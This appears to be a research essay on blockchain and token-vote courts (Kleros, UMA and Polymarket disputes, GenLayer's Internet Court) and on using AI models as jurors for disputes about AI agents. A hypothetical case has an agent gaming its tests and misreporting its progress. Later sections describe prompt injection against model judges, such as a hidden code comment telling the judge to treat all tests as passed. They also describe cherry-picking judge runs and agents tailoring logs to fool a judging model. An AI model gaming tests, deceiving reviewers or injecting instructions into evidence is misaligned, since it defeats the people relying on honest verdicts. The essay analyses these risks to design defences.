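Wolters Kluwer's *Decentralised Justice and the New York Convention* identifies several obstacles to enforcing blockchain court rulings. The convention covers awards made in the territory of a state, but a blockchain court may have no legal seat. The convention also requires a written agreement to arbitrate. A judge may refuse to enforce a ruling by pseudonymous jurors if one side had no proper chance to present its case.

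A Mexican case suggests a way around these problems. In May 2021, a Mexican court enforced an award in which a human arbitrator had adopted a Kleros ruling. The arbitrator apparently did not scrutinise the ruling much, and the article proposes that future arbitrators should check both the fairness of the procedure and the substance of the result. It also cites Belgium, which abolished the right to challenge certain international awards in 1985, hoping to attract arbitration. Businesses stayed away because they wanted a way to challenge bad awards, and Belgium reversed the change in 1998.

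Hochgürtel and Eidenmüller object that these jurors are guessing instead of judging, and naming a legal seat in the contract would not answer that objection. An arbitrator who actually examined the case would answer it, but the parties would then have to pay for both the arbitrator and the jury. A staked jury was supposed to spare them the expense of an arbitrator in a 2,000-dollar dispute.

Kyriakides, Manolova and Zacharopoulos (2026), in *Decentralised Justice*, are more sympathetic to Kleros, which they see as a complement to courts. They value its public rules and human jurors, especially compared with AI systems whose reasoning nobody can inspect. But they worry that wealthy stakers dominate some pools, that some jurors treat the work as a way to earn a return on their tokens, and that people unfamiliar with cryptocurrency are at a disadvantage. They rely on earlier articles rather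 than a new analysis of votes, so they can't say how often these problems change a result. They also think that paying jurors to agree suits disputes about facts and clear rules better than disputes about values or rights.

### How close this comes to disputes about agents

None of the cases on Kleros's list of famous disputes concerns the conduct of an AI agent, but agents are beginning to use the court. In May 2026 Kleros published instructions that let them upload evidence and submit or challenge list entries. It plans to add instructions for verifying agents registered under ERC-8004.

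Case A is the closest to what Kleros was designed for, and Kleros jurors have decided escrow disputes. But in most of the cases with published counts, jurors decided whether a list entry followed a written policy, which takes much less work than testing a website. The court's new escrow application began working with USDC only in February 2026, after developers fixed an error in how it handled decimals.

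The insurance claims resemble case B. The losses were on a public record, the sums were large, and the jurors had to decide how a disputed text applied to the losses. Jurors can handle such questions, but these were also the cases in which someone with a financial interest in the outcome allegedly controlled most of the votes.

The closest precedent for case C is Baer, where jurors had to recognise a deception. A phone call was enough to expose the invented research group. No published Kleros case has required jurors to study an agent's log or rerun a model.

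## What token-holder votes on UMA have shown

Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, sends disputed bets to a vote of UMA's token holders. This has produced the largest public record of people staking money on answers that a vote can overturn. It covers far more claims and far larger sums than Kleros has handled, although Kleros may have put more disputes to a vote. UMA does not select a panel for each dispute, so the same large holders can vote in every one, including those they have bet on.

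### From a bet to a vote

Traders on Polymarket buy shares in "yes" or "no". After the event, each share in the winning side pays one dollar and the others pay nothing, so somebody has to tell the contract which side won. A proposer names the winning side and posts a bond, typically 750 dollars. Others then have two hours to object. If nobody does, the contract pays the winners, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.

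Anyone who objects must post a bond of the same size. The first objection cancels the proposal and starts a second round, so a simple mistake doesn't take up the voters' time. Token holders vote only if somebody objects again. They have 24 to 48 hours to argue in public chat channels, and the vote then takes about two days. Besides yes and no, they can choose an even split or "too early", which sends the question back for another proposal.

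Voters seal their votes, but the open discussion beforehand can show small holders which way the large ones lean. A holder who wants to avoid a penalty can then vote the same way without looking at the evidence.

### One dispute per hundred proposals

*Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reconstructs this process from the blockchain records of 185,550 questions, which contain 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes, or about one dispute per hundred proposals. UMA says that 99.8 percent of requests end without a challenge, which implies a rate a fifth as high. The two figures may count different things. In *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*, a Polymarket spokeswoman says that 0.2 percent of betting contracts reach a token vote. Many disputes end before that stage. Nechepurenko found 1,477 replacement requests, most of them presumably caused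 by a first objection.

More than half of the challenges that Liu and colleagues studied concerned premature proposals, which take little judgement to resolve. UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) explains that Polymarket's contract requests the result from UMA as soon as a market opens, so a proposer can answer before the event has taken place. If the same share of Nechepurenko's disputes concerned premature proposals, at most about 800 of them were about anything else.

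A low dispute rate is also weak evidence that the undisputed answers are right, because objecting puts 750 dollars at risk and a trader with 40 dollars in a small market has little reason to do that. Coinlive, summarising a Bloomberg analysis, reports that disputes are more frequent in markets with more trading.

Polymarket can also clarify a question's rules during betting. Nechepurenko matched clarifications to requests in 1,711 cases, and in 83 percent of them the clarification came after the request was created but before anyone proposed a result. The request is created when the market opens. This period therefore includes all the trading before the first proposal, so the figure doesn't show that Polymarket rewrites rules once the result is known. But Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2026) point out in *SoK: Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* that a clarification can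 still change what earlier traders have bet on. Some traders also never see it. Polymarket says that clarifications can't change a question's fundamental intent and that voters should take them into account. An operator would have a similar problem if a client could explain what "moderate risk" meant after the agent had begun to trade.

### Who casts the votes

A few wallets hold most of the voting power. An October 2025 estimate gave the five largest 45.6 percent of the votes and the 13 largest over 65 percent, roughly the share an outcome needs to pass. More recent figures are similar. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports a May 2026 Wall Street Journal analysis in which the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power in most disputes. The Bloomberg analysis, which covered three years and more than 6,400 voting addresses,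 found that nine wallets held nearly half of the voting power.

According to Coinlive, those nine wallets were on the winning side in almost all disputes. Their owners may judge well, but the voting rule would produce the same result if they judged badly. If wallets with half of the staked tokens vote together, the other holders can't reach 65 percent without them.

One owner can have several wallets, so the true concentration could be higher than these figures. A wallet can also represent many people. *Strange Judges*, a blog post about the Journal's findings, describes a company called UMA.rocks that lets holders pool their tokens and leave the voting to a committee. UMA.rocks cast about 8 percent of the votes in recent disputes.

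The Journal also linked at least 60 percent of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a bet on the result. The true share may be higher, because voters can bet from accounts that nobody has linked to them. But the figure doesn't show how large the bets were or whether those voters changed any result.

As in Kleros's case 302, a bet can give a voter the same incentive as a bribe without anyone offering one. Liu and colleagues describe how shares in the losing side may trade for almost nothing once the true outcome is clear. At 3 cents each, 100,000 such shares cost 3,000 dollars, and they pay 100,000 dollars if the vote settles on the wrong outcome.

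A former member of the UMA.rocks committee, known as Scout, openly defended voting on disputes while holding bets on them. The company had removed Scout over allegations of manipulation, which Scout denied. Scout argued that voters with no bet spend "five minutes max" on research, while those with money at stake have a reason to find the right answer. The claim about voters with no bet fits the theory of rational ignorance, but the claim about those with money at stake is less convincing. A bet gives a voter a reason to read the evidence, but also a reason to vote for their own side whatever the evidence shows.

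### The mineral deal

In March 2025, Polymarket had an open market, with about $7 million traded, on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Somebody proposed "yes" although, according to Liu and colleagues, public evidence showed that there was no qualifying agreement yet. Others challenged the proposal, but UMA token holders voted to confirm it, and the "yes" shares paid out. One holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes.

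A quarter of the votes isn't enough to win. Under a 65 percent threshold, other voters must have added at least 40 percent of all votes, which is more than half of those the large holder didn't control. Some of these voters may have held "yes" shares. Bribes could also explain their votes, but so could herding, which requires no payments. A small holder who knew that a quarter of the votes would go to "yes" and expected several other large wallets to follow would do best to vote the same way.

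The wording of the question seems to have been a smaller problem here than in most famous disputes. But to voters who saw that there was no deal, two answers could look reasonable. "Too early" was correct because the deadline had not passed, but "no" may also have seemed right. If these voters expected each other to split between the two, "yes" became a safer vote. Lesaege and colleagues warn about this vote-splitting problem.

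The mineral deal is therefore best explained by concentrated voting power, probably with some herding. The vote doesn't show what the large holder had bet, so it can't establish whether there was also a conflict of interest. Liu and colleagues treat the result as a failure of security. In the article that recalls the case, Polymarket's spokeswoman defends the system by saying that few contracts reach a vote and that the system spreads authority across a "transparent, marketwide framework". Neither point addresses whether the voters were right. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, conceded in a talk at Harvard Business School that the process was "messy" and said fixes were coming.

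A randomly drawn jury would have been harder for one holder to capture. Someone with a quarter of the stake, spread over several keys, would control a panel of three only about 16 percent of the time. But three jurors deciding a $7 million question would be obvious targets for bribes.

### Zelensky's suit

In a far larger market, traders bet on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, put the trading at over 200 million dollars, and The Defiant put it at 237 million. In late June, Zelensky wore a dark jacket, a shirt and trousers to a NATO summit. Outlets including the BBC and the New York Post called the outfit a suit. Some traders objected that he wore no tie and that the jacket and trousers did not match, although Rahman and colleagues describe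 the trousers as matching.

Proposers submitted both "yes" and "no", and others challenged both. The token holders decided on "no". Traders who had bet on "yes" were outraged and complained that a few people had imposed a subjective reading. Hart Lambur, a co-founder of UMA, rejected the claims of manipulation.

In *‘This Isn’t Decentralized,’ Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy’s Suit Controversy Unfolds*, a prominent bettor called RememberAmalek argued that the penalties encourage people to vote with what they believe is the majority, whatever the facts. Economists have the same objection to paying jurors to agree. The outcome of the vote can't show whether voters did this in the suit case. If a large group sincerely thought that the jacket was not a suit, and the rest followed to avoid a penalty, the record would look the same as if everyone had judged independently.

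Even a near-unanimous vote doesn't solve this problem. In another disputed market, token holders decided in June 2026 that the bitcoin-holding company Strategy had not sold any bitcoin by the deadline. "No" received 98.6 percent of the voting power, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), and traders kept protesting. Near-unanimous votes would be common if the evidence was overwhelming, but also if voters were good at predicting each other's votes.

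The suit dispute arose mainly from an ambiguous question. Herding may have increased the majority, and some voters may have had bets on the result, but the question would have been hard even for tailors. In 2024, after a vote on whether Donald Trump's son Barron was involved in launching a cryptocurrency, Lambur had similarly told DL News that the evidence was ambiguous and that voters had picked "the least bad answer".

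Better drafting can prevent some of these disputes. Rahman and colleagues mention a later market on whether Trump and Putin would hug, whose rules included a paragraph defining a hug. Yet in June 2026, the outcome of a $345 million market depended on the word "permanent". The market required a permanent end to hostilities between the United States and Iran, but the two countries had announced an interim agreement (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*).

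Wen and colleagues tested whether AI models could predict which markets would be disputed. They showed four models the rules of 549 markets that had led to disputes and 549 that had not. The best model was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This may be because some disputes come from events that the rule writers did not foresee, and others from answers proposed too early, which even a perfectly clear rule doesn't prevent. Newer models might do better, but an operator probably can't remove the risk of a dispute by writing a longer mandate.

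### Restricting who can propose

UMA and Polymarket responded to the growing number of bad proposals by restricting who can submit proposals. In July 2025, *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025) proposed a new version of UMA's contract that Polymarket would manage. Disputes would still go to UMA's stakers. The contract lets Polymarket accept proposals only from an approved list, and enforcement began on 5 September with 37 addresses on the list.

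Figures from Polymarket Guide's *The Proposer Whitelist* suggest why such a short list could help. Proposers on the initial list had made 96 percent of recent proposals, and 99.7 percent of their answers were accurate, compared with 85.8 percent for everyone else. The excluded 4 percent of proposals therefore contained about two thirds of the errors, and removing them should reduce the error rate by about 65 percent. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that incorrect proposals fell by nearly that much, 59 percent, in the first month compared with August, and that disputes fell by 68 percent.

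UMA's default list of approved proposers had grown to 177 addresses by November 2025. To qualify, a proposer needs at least five proposals within six months and an accuracy of about 95 percent. Risk Labs, the organisation behind UMA, manages the list and can depart from these criteria, according to UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist*. The first list also included members of the Risk Labs and Polymarket teams, who did not need a minimum record. This gives a few companies more power, but anyone can still challenge a proposal.

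The list improved the first answers but did not change how the final vote worked. Disputes still grew along with Polymarket. By mid-May 2026, more than 1,150 markets had been disputed that year, more than in all of 2025. Coinlive reports that Polymarket and Risk Labs have shelved their plans to improve the process. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) describes a July lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of establishing the truth is open to manipulation.

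### How Polymarket settles disputes at the end of 2026

Polymarket's documentation in late November 2026 still says that a question goes to UMA's token holders after a second dispute. It also says that anyone can propose an answer, but Polymarket Guide says that most markets accept proposals only from listed addresses. An audit by the security company OpenZeppelin describes a contract that connects Polymarket's newer markets to the same managed version of UMA, whose administrators can set the bond size, challenge period and list of proposers for individual requests.

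It is less clear whether Polymarket could overrule a vote. The Defiant says it can't. Nechepurenko found functions in the code of Polymarket's contracts that let administrators pause a question, reset it or, after a safety period and under certain conditions, resolve it by hand. This doesn't show that anyone has used those functions against a vote, but traders who want a ruling that no company can change would need to know who controls them.

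Some markets never go to a vote. Polymarket settles bets on whether a price will rise or fall by comparing two average prices from the data service Chainlink, so the same data always give the same result. This resembles using a program to check the one-fifth limit in case B, and it means that people who might have bet on a question don't decide it when a program can.

On its regulated American site, Polymarket doesn't use token holders. The company's own Markets Team checks whether a market's conditions have been met, according to Polymarket Guide. Chepkova's legal explanation for the difference is that outsourcing disputes to UMA strengthened Polymarket's argument that its offshore site was decentralised and outside the American regulator's jurisdiction. Its rival Kalshi, which the regulator supervises, decides disputes itself. If token votes appeal partly because no company is responsible,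 that is a poor reason to use them for overseeing agents, where clients want somebody to be responsible.

Employees can have conflicts of interest too. In December 2025, traders had bet more than $59 million on whether Polymarket would launch its American site before the end of the year. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reports that the company had opened the site to a small group of testers, and that traders disagreed about whether that counted as a launch. The question went to a token vote. A decision by Polymarket's own staff would have been even harder to defend, because the company controlled both the event and the wording of the market.

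### When the vote defines the answer

Liu and colleagues point out that in UMA's system the winning vote is the correct outcome by definition. There is no independent check, so the published measures of accuracy, which all use the vote as the standard, are hard to interpret. A proposer whose answer loses the vote is counted as wrong, even if the answer was true. The large wallets have an excellent record because they agree with results that they helped to decide. Studies in which AI models reproduce most of UMA's rulings also measure only agreement with the vote. A reader could not tell from any of these figures if token holders were wrong in a fifth of all disputes.

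The mineral deal ruling looked like an error because anyone could compare it with the news. The suit market had no outside standard to check the ruling against, since everyone could see the photographs and people still disagreed. A dispute over "moderate risk" in case B would resemble the suit market.

In case C, only the parties and the jurors might see the agent's log, especially if it contained private data or source code, so outsiders might not be able to dispute the ruling. Polymarket's disputes attract thousands of words of criticism because traders have money at stake and much of the evidence is public. If jurors cleared a deceptive agent because its summary was convincing, the public record would show only a majority, a payment and perhaps a penalty for one juror. To find out how often such rulings are wrong, somebody would have to preserve the evidence and have other people judge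 a sample of the cases again, without paying them to match the original vote.

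## AI models as jurors

In case C, where a client accuses an agent of gaming its tests and lying about it, a human juror might need two working days to study the evidence. An AI model can read the same log in minutes for very little money. If jurors skip the evidence because it takes too long to read, replacing them with models looks like an obvious solution. Models could also keep pace with the agents they judge. *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (The Sociable, 2026) quotes David Riudor, who runs the GenLayer Foundation and expects agents to "disagree at machine speed", and contrasts this with US civil disputes, which take 344 days on average.

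### Internet Court

A consortium of 27 companies led by the GenLayer Foundation launched Internet Court on 10 July 2026 as an open standard for disputes between AI agents. Internet Court's *internetcourt* (March 2026), a set of instructions for agents, describes how an earlier version worked on a test network with play money.

In case A, the client would put 2,000 USDC into a contract and write a claim for the jury to evaluate, such as "the website does not meet the specification", along with instructions for the jury and rules about evidence. The operator would then accept the agreement. When the job ends, each side proposes an outcome, and the contract pays out at once if the proposals match. Otherwise, either side can raise a dispute, and each submits evidence once. A jury of AI models then decides whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or is insufficient. If it is insufficient,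 the money goes to the agreement's creator, here the client.

The evidence has to be plain text, without files or links, so the jury could not open the disputed website. Each side can submit 10,000 characters in the document's example, though the creator of an agreement can change this limit. The software repair logs that Zhang and colleagues collected averaged about 450,000 characters. Under the example's limit, an operator could show the jury about 2 percent of such a log and would choose which 2 percent, so a model juror could not use its ability to read the whole log.

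The jury runs on GenLayer, a network of computers called validators, each connected to an AI model. TokenPost's *GenLayer Introduces AI-Powered Blockchain Court for On-Chain Dispute Resolution* puts their number at 1,000, and GenLayer picks a small group at random for each case. One validator, the leader, works through the case and proposes a result. The others work through it themselves and submit encrypted votes on whether to accept the leader's result, and the majority decides. Their answers don't have to match the leader's word for word, because GenLayer lets validators treat differently worded answers as equivalent.

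Anyone can appeal by posting a bond. GenLayer's *Appeals Process* explains that new validators join the original ones and first decide whether to reopen the case. If they do, a new leader judges it again and the whole group votes. The number of validators doubles with each further appeal until a majority agrees or every validator has taken part.

The version of Internet Court launched in July lets agents use Kleros or UMA instead of an AI jury, so it is now partly a way of choosing between courts. SourcePulse's *internet-court-skill* describes agents choosing in advance how disputes will be judged and writing that choice into their contract.

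### Fixing the judge in the contract

Procedure manifests give the parties more control over the judge. *RFC* proposes that both sides agree before the job on the exact models, the prompts, the number of runs and how to combine the results. They would also agree on what evidence counts, who wins if the answer is unclear, and how the contract divides the money. Because a run is cheap, either side can try the judge before filing a dispute, so the manifest also works as an acceptance test.

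The first draft gave the example of a website similar to the one in case A. Three models each judge five requirements five times, and a majority decides each requirement. The requirements have weights totalling 100, and the operator gets paid if the weights of those it meets add up to at least 80. If a model's confidence in its answer is below 0.7, the requirement is decided against the operator by default.

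A participant in the discussion showed that this procedure was incomplete because the draft didn't specify whether to use the mean or the median of a model's confidence scores. If a model reports 0.99, 0.99, 0.69, 0.69 and 0.69 in its five runs, the mean of 0.81 is high enough but the median of 0.69 is not. In the participant's example, the same model answers led to the money being released under one choice and refunded under the other.

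The next draft removed confidence from the calculation. All the models must agree on each requirement, and any disagreement goes against the party with the burden of proof. The author advises parties to negotiate that burden as carefully as the price, and accepts that following the format makes a procedure complete but not necessarily fair.

The operator of an AI judge could still run it twenty times and submit the five most favourable results. If the model favours the operator in one run out of five, the operator would win a majority of five honest runs about 6 percent of the time. Choosing five results out of twenty raises that to about 79 percent. The proposed solution numbers each run in advance and accepts only one result per number. But the company that hosts the model could sign two results with the same number, or someone could hide an unfavourable result by reporting a lost connection.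 This problem disappears if the parties can run the model on their own computers and always get the same output from the same input.

A model's owner may also retire it before the contract ends, so the parties need to name a replacement when they sign.

### Many models, checked by people

Buterin has suggested keeping people as the final authority but using them sparingly. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls 'AI governance' a "bad idea"* describes his proposal for an open market in which different developers contribute models. Anyone can trigger a spot check, which a human jury evaluates. If a court used this design for disputes about agents, several models could rule on each case, and those that did best in the checks would get more of the work. The court could also check a random sample of rulings, so that developers would not know in advance which ones people would examine.

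This would make human review much more affordable. Paying three people enough to study case C carefully would cost about 3,600 dollars. If they checked only one such case in twenty, the average across all cases would be 180 dollars. With so few cases to check, the court could hire vetted experts at professional rates instead of paying strangers for agreeing with each other.

Random checks can identify a model that is often wrong, but they are much worse at catching one corrupt ruling. In case B, a false ruling could save the operator a bond of about 31,600 dollars. If the court checks one case in twenty at random, the model's owner would have to forfeit about 632,000 dollars for the expected penalty to match that gain. Letting anyone request a check helps because the client who lost has a good reason to request one.

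### How often models agree with people

The most encouraging results come from UMA's disputes. Wen and colleagues tested five models with web search on 259 disputed Polymarket questions, running each model three times and taking its majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the final outcome in 89.58 percent of cases, with Qwen Max and Claude 4.5 Sonnet close behind. The weakest model, a search version of GPT-4o, matched it in 71.43 percent.

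These figures measure only agreement with the official outcome, so a model would lose a point for the correct answer that there was no mineral deal. High agreement suggests that a model could replace the vote at much lower cost with similar results, including similar mistakes.

The test may also have been easier than it looks. It includes any resolved market with at least one dispute, but on Polymarket a first dispute only leads to a new proposal, so some of the 259 questions may never have reached a token vote. The researchers told the models to search only for information from before the decision, but searches could still have returned later articles that gave the answer.

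Models did much worse at predicting what human jurors decide in shopping disputes. In *CyberJurors*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,000 cases from an e-commerce platform where 17 volunteers vote on each dispute. Buyers and sellers submit messages, photos and videos over several rounds. The 14 individual models they tested agreed with the human majority in 41 to 64 percent of cases. Sellers won 62.6 percent of all cases, so always voting for the seller would do about as well as the best of these models.

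The difference probably comes from the kind of question. News reports settle many Polymarket questions, while the shopping disputes depend on small visual details and on what the platform's users consider fair. In a dispute about a hat, a model noticed yellowing in the photos but also invented a claim that the hat was "97% new". Case A is more like the shopping disputes than like questions that news reports can settle. Clear standards would help, though. Adding the platform's rules to the prompt of one of the weaker models raised its agreement by 4.6 percentage points.

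The newest models in both studies date from 2025, and several are older. Developers have since released much stronger ones. In the more recent test on 99 Lemon complaints, Claude Opus 4.7 ruled for the customer 11 more times than ChatGPT 5.5, so they must have disagreed in at least 11 cases. Better models may still disagree on questions that call for judgement, and a party's chances could depend on which model the contract names.

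### The same case, judged twice

A single model's verdicts can also vary between runs. One developer in the procedure manifest discussion had used a model to decide whether deliveries met a contract, with its settings fixed to make its output as repeatable as possible. About 4 percent of verdicts changed when the developer reran the model on the same evidence. Most of these were borderline cases where the work only partly met a requirement. The developer also found that a verdict could change on the next run even when the model had reported 0.9 confidence in it.

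This is an anecdote from one project, but the pattern would matter a great deal in a court. If one delivery in ten were disputed and all the unstable verdicts were among those disputes, 40 percent of disputed cases would have an unstable verdict. Another developer in the same discussion reported that in borderline cases the stated confidence and the number of listed problems changed, but the verdict was much more stable.

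Wen and colleagues found that Qwen Max gave the same answer in all three runs for 96 percent of the disputed markets, compared with 88 percent for DeepSeek V3.1. Despite this difference, the two models matched the official outcomes almost equally often.

Part of the instability arises because companies process many users' requests together, and the size of the group can slightly change the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. A small difference early in an answer can lead to different words later. According to a participant in the discussion, software that prevents this exists but reduces the number of requests a computer can handle by at least a third.

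### Why adding more models may not help

GenLayer bases its case for panels on Condorcet's theorem, which requires jurors to make independent errors. AI models may learn from much of the same text and share many of the same weaknesses.

The effect of shared errors can be worked out from variance, a measure of how widely errors scatter. Suppose each of n jurors makes errors with variance v, and any two jurors' errors have a correlation of c. A correlation of 0 means that their errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they always make the same ones. The variance of the panel's average error is then

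v × (1 + (n − 1)c) / n.

For m independent jurors, the variance would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)c).

The table shows how many independent jurors each panel is worth by this measure.

| Correlation between errors | 3 jurors | 7 jurors | 31 jurors | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 31.0 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
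| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a panel of 31 jurors is equivalent to about two independent jurors, and adding more jurors could not raise that above two.

The formula doesn't determine exactly how often a majority is right, because that also depends on when the errors coincide. Suppose jurors are right 70 percent of the time, and that they all copy the same source in half of all cases and judge independently in the other half. The correlation between their errors is then 0.5. A panel of 31 is right about 85 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent if its members were always independent, and a panel of a thousand could not do better than 85 percent.

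Kota (2026) measured correlations of this size in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*. Three models, GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3, answered 1,189 questions from the betting site Kalshi. Each received the same search results, limited to documents published up to a day after the question was resolved. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.529 to 0.689, although the models came from three different companies. By the formula above, the panel was equivalent to between 1.3 and 1.5 independent jurors.

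The best single model agreed with Kalshi's ruling 82.42 percent of the time, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence raised this to 83.43 percent. A simple majority of three models, each as accurate as the best one and with independent errors, would have agreed about 92 percent of the time. Kalshi's staff decide these outcomes from sources named in advance, so their rulings are a less circular standard than a token vote, but probably few of the questions were as contentious as a dispute that reaches a court.

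In a second test, the models read each other's reasoning and could change their answers. Agreement with Kalshi fell to about 76 percent, below that of every model on its own. Kota attributes the fall to confident models that persuaded others to abandon correct answers. Something similar may have happened at a mock trial reported by UNC Hussman, the journalism school of the University of North Carolina. ChatGPT leaned towards a guilty verdict until it heard from Grok and Claude, and all three then voted to acquit, although the court in the real case had convicted. One trial proves little, and the court may have been wrong, but models that agree after a discussion have not given three separate opinions.

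Sun, Liu and colleagues found a benefit from discussion. Their system gave one model 17 personas, and the simulated jurors could read some of each other's reasons. Agreement with the human majority rose from 67.3 percent for a single juror to 70.2 percent for all 17, and adding past rulings raised it to 72.5 percent. The full system processed about 17 times as much text as the single juror. Improving how the single juror searched the evidence had already raised agreement by more than adding the other 16 jurors did.

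An appeal to more models could repeat the first panel's mistake with a larger majority. GenLayer's rule of doubling the validators on appeal makes a verdict more reliable only if the added validators make different errors from the first panel.

### The model's answer as the focal point

A court with human jurors can have the same problem, because its program receives only votes and can't detect whether jurors asked a model for advice. Suppose the jurors in Schuh's three-seat panel can all get a verdict from the same popular model in a minute, and each knows that the others can too. The model's answer then becomes an easy focal point, even for jurors who don't trust it.

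Suppose a juror reads the file in case A and concludes that the client deserves a refund, but the model's answer favours the operator. If she thinks each colleague is 90 percent likely to follow the model, she can expect a vote for the refund to leave her 164 dollars worse off than a vote for the operator. Reading the file also took 60 dollars' worth of her time. After a few cases like this, she would probably read only the model's answer.

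Paying AI jurors for matching the majority could reduce the variety of models for the same reason. A juror running an unusual model would disagree with the majority more often, including when the majority is wrong, and would earn less. Its owner could earn more by switching to the model most other jurors use. GenLayer relies on a variety of models for its security, so such a payment rule would make it less secure.

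### Evidence written for a machine

An operator who knows a model will judge the case can write evidence to influence it. Some of this is ordinary persuasion, such as a well-organised, confident summary. A more direct method is prompt injection, where the operator hides instructions to the model in the material it reads. For example, the operator could add a comment to a website's code saying that all tests should be treated as passed. A person would find that suspicious, but a model might follow the instruction.

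GenLayer's *Prompt Injection* advises developers to limit what users can submit and which answers a model can give. A court can easily limit the answers to a few verdicts, but it can't do much to limit what the parties submit, because they have to present evidence in their own words. The same page recommends human review for critical decisions.

GenLayer's other defence is to make its jurors unpredictable. Its *Greyboxing Documentation* suggests that each validator use different models, change their settings at random and rewrite the prompts. It also supplies filters that remove invisible characters from text and add noise to images. Each validator's owner has to set up these defences, because an attacker could study any standard version.

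GenLayer argues that fooling three models out of five is harder than fooling one. If an attack works on each model 30 percent of the time, independently, it fools at least three out of five about 16 percent of the time. But if it works on each 60 percent of the time, it fools the panel about 68 percent of the time, so the panel is less secure than a single model. If all five have the same weakness, the panel is no safer than one model. GenLayer's *Universal Attacks* acknowledges that a single input can fool many models, and part of its proposed defence is to choose validators at random. Random choice makes the panel harder to predict but doesn't help if the attack works on most of the models in the pool.

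Procedure manifests take the opposite approach by making everything about the judge public. An honest operator can check in advance whether its work will pass, but a dishonest one can keep rewriting its evidence until the judge accepts it. According to Kota, UMA's experimental bot costs about half a cent per question. At that price, an operator could test a thousand versions for five dollars. Participants in the manifest discussion warn that operators may also optimise the work itself for the judge instead of the client's needs. A website could satisfy every line of a checklist and still be unpleasant to use.

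### Models judging models

AI models can read long logs at low cost, which would help most in Case C. A model could go through all 287 steps of an average software repair log, compare each claim with the test results and point out contradictions. If the original model is still available, software could also rerun it many times under changed conditions.

But a model may be a poor judge of another model's honesty. If the juror and the agent come from the same developer, they may share training data and habits of reasoning. The juror might then accept the agent's excuse for returning stored answers because it would have produced a similar excuse itself. Kota's correlations came from models made by different companies, and copies of one model would presumably share even more errors. In the experiment with discussion, models sometimes gave up a correct answer after reading a confident but wrong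 explanation, and an agent's false progress report can be just such an explanation.

The agent may also have tailored its log to the model judging it. If its developers trained it against a similar model, it could have learned, without anyone intending it, which explanations that model accepts. Using a juror model from another company reduces this risk, but the measured correlations suggest that it would not eliminate it. In case C, it is safer to have models find the relevant passages for people, who can check the original log before deciding.

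### When people should take over

Disagreement between models can help a court decide which cases need human attention. In Kota's study, the three models agreed with high confidence on 47 percent of the questions, and on those they matched Kalshi 97.87 percent of the time. The overall rate was 83.43 percent, which implies about 71 percent on the remaining questions. Kota proposes settling the first group automatically and sending the rest to people.

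This would save a lot of work on routine questions. It would save less in a court for AI agents, because the parties would probably settle many of the clear cases without filing a dispute. The borderline cases, which need human jurors, would remain.

Unanimity also doesn't rule out an error that all the models share. In Kota's data, the models were confidently and unanimously wrong on about a dozen questions, and an operator who designs evidence to fool them would try to cause this. So the losing side should be able to appeal to people even when every model agrees, and the court should check some unanimous rulings at random. The people who hear an appeal should read the evidence before they see the models' verdict, because otherwise that verdict would be the easiest answer to agree on.
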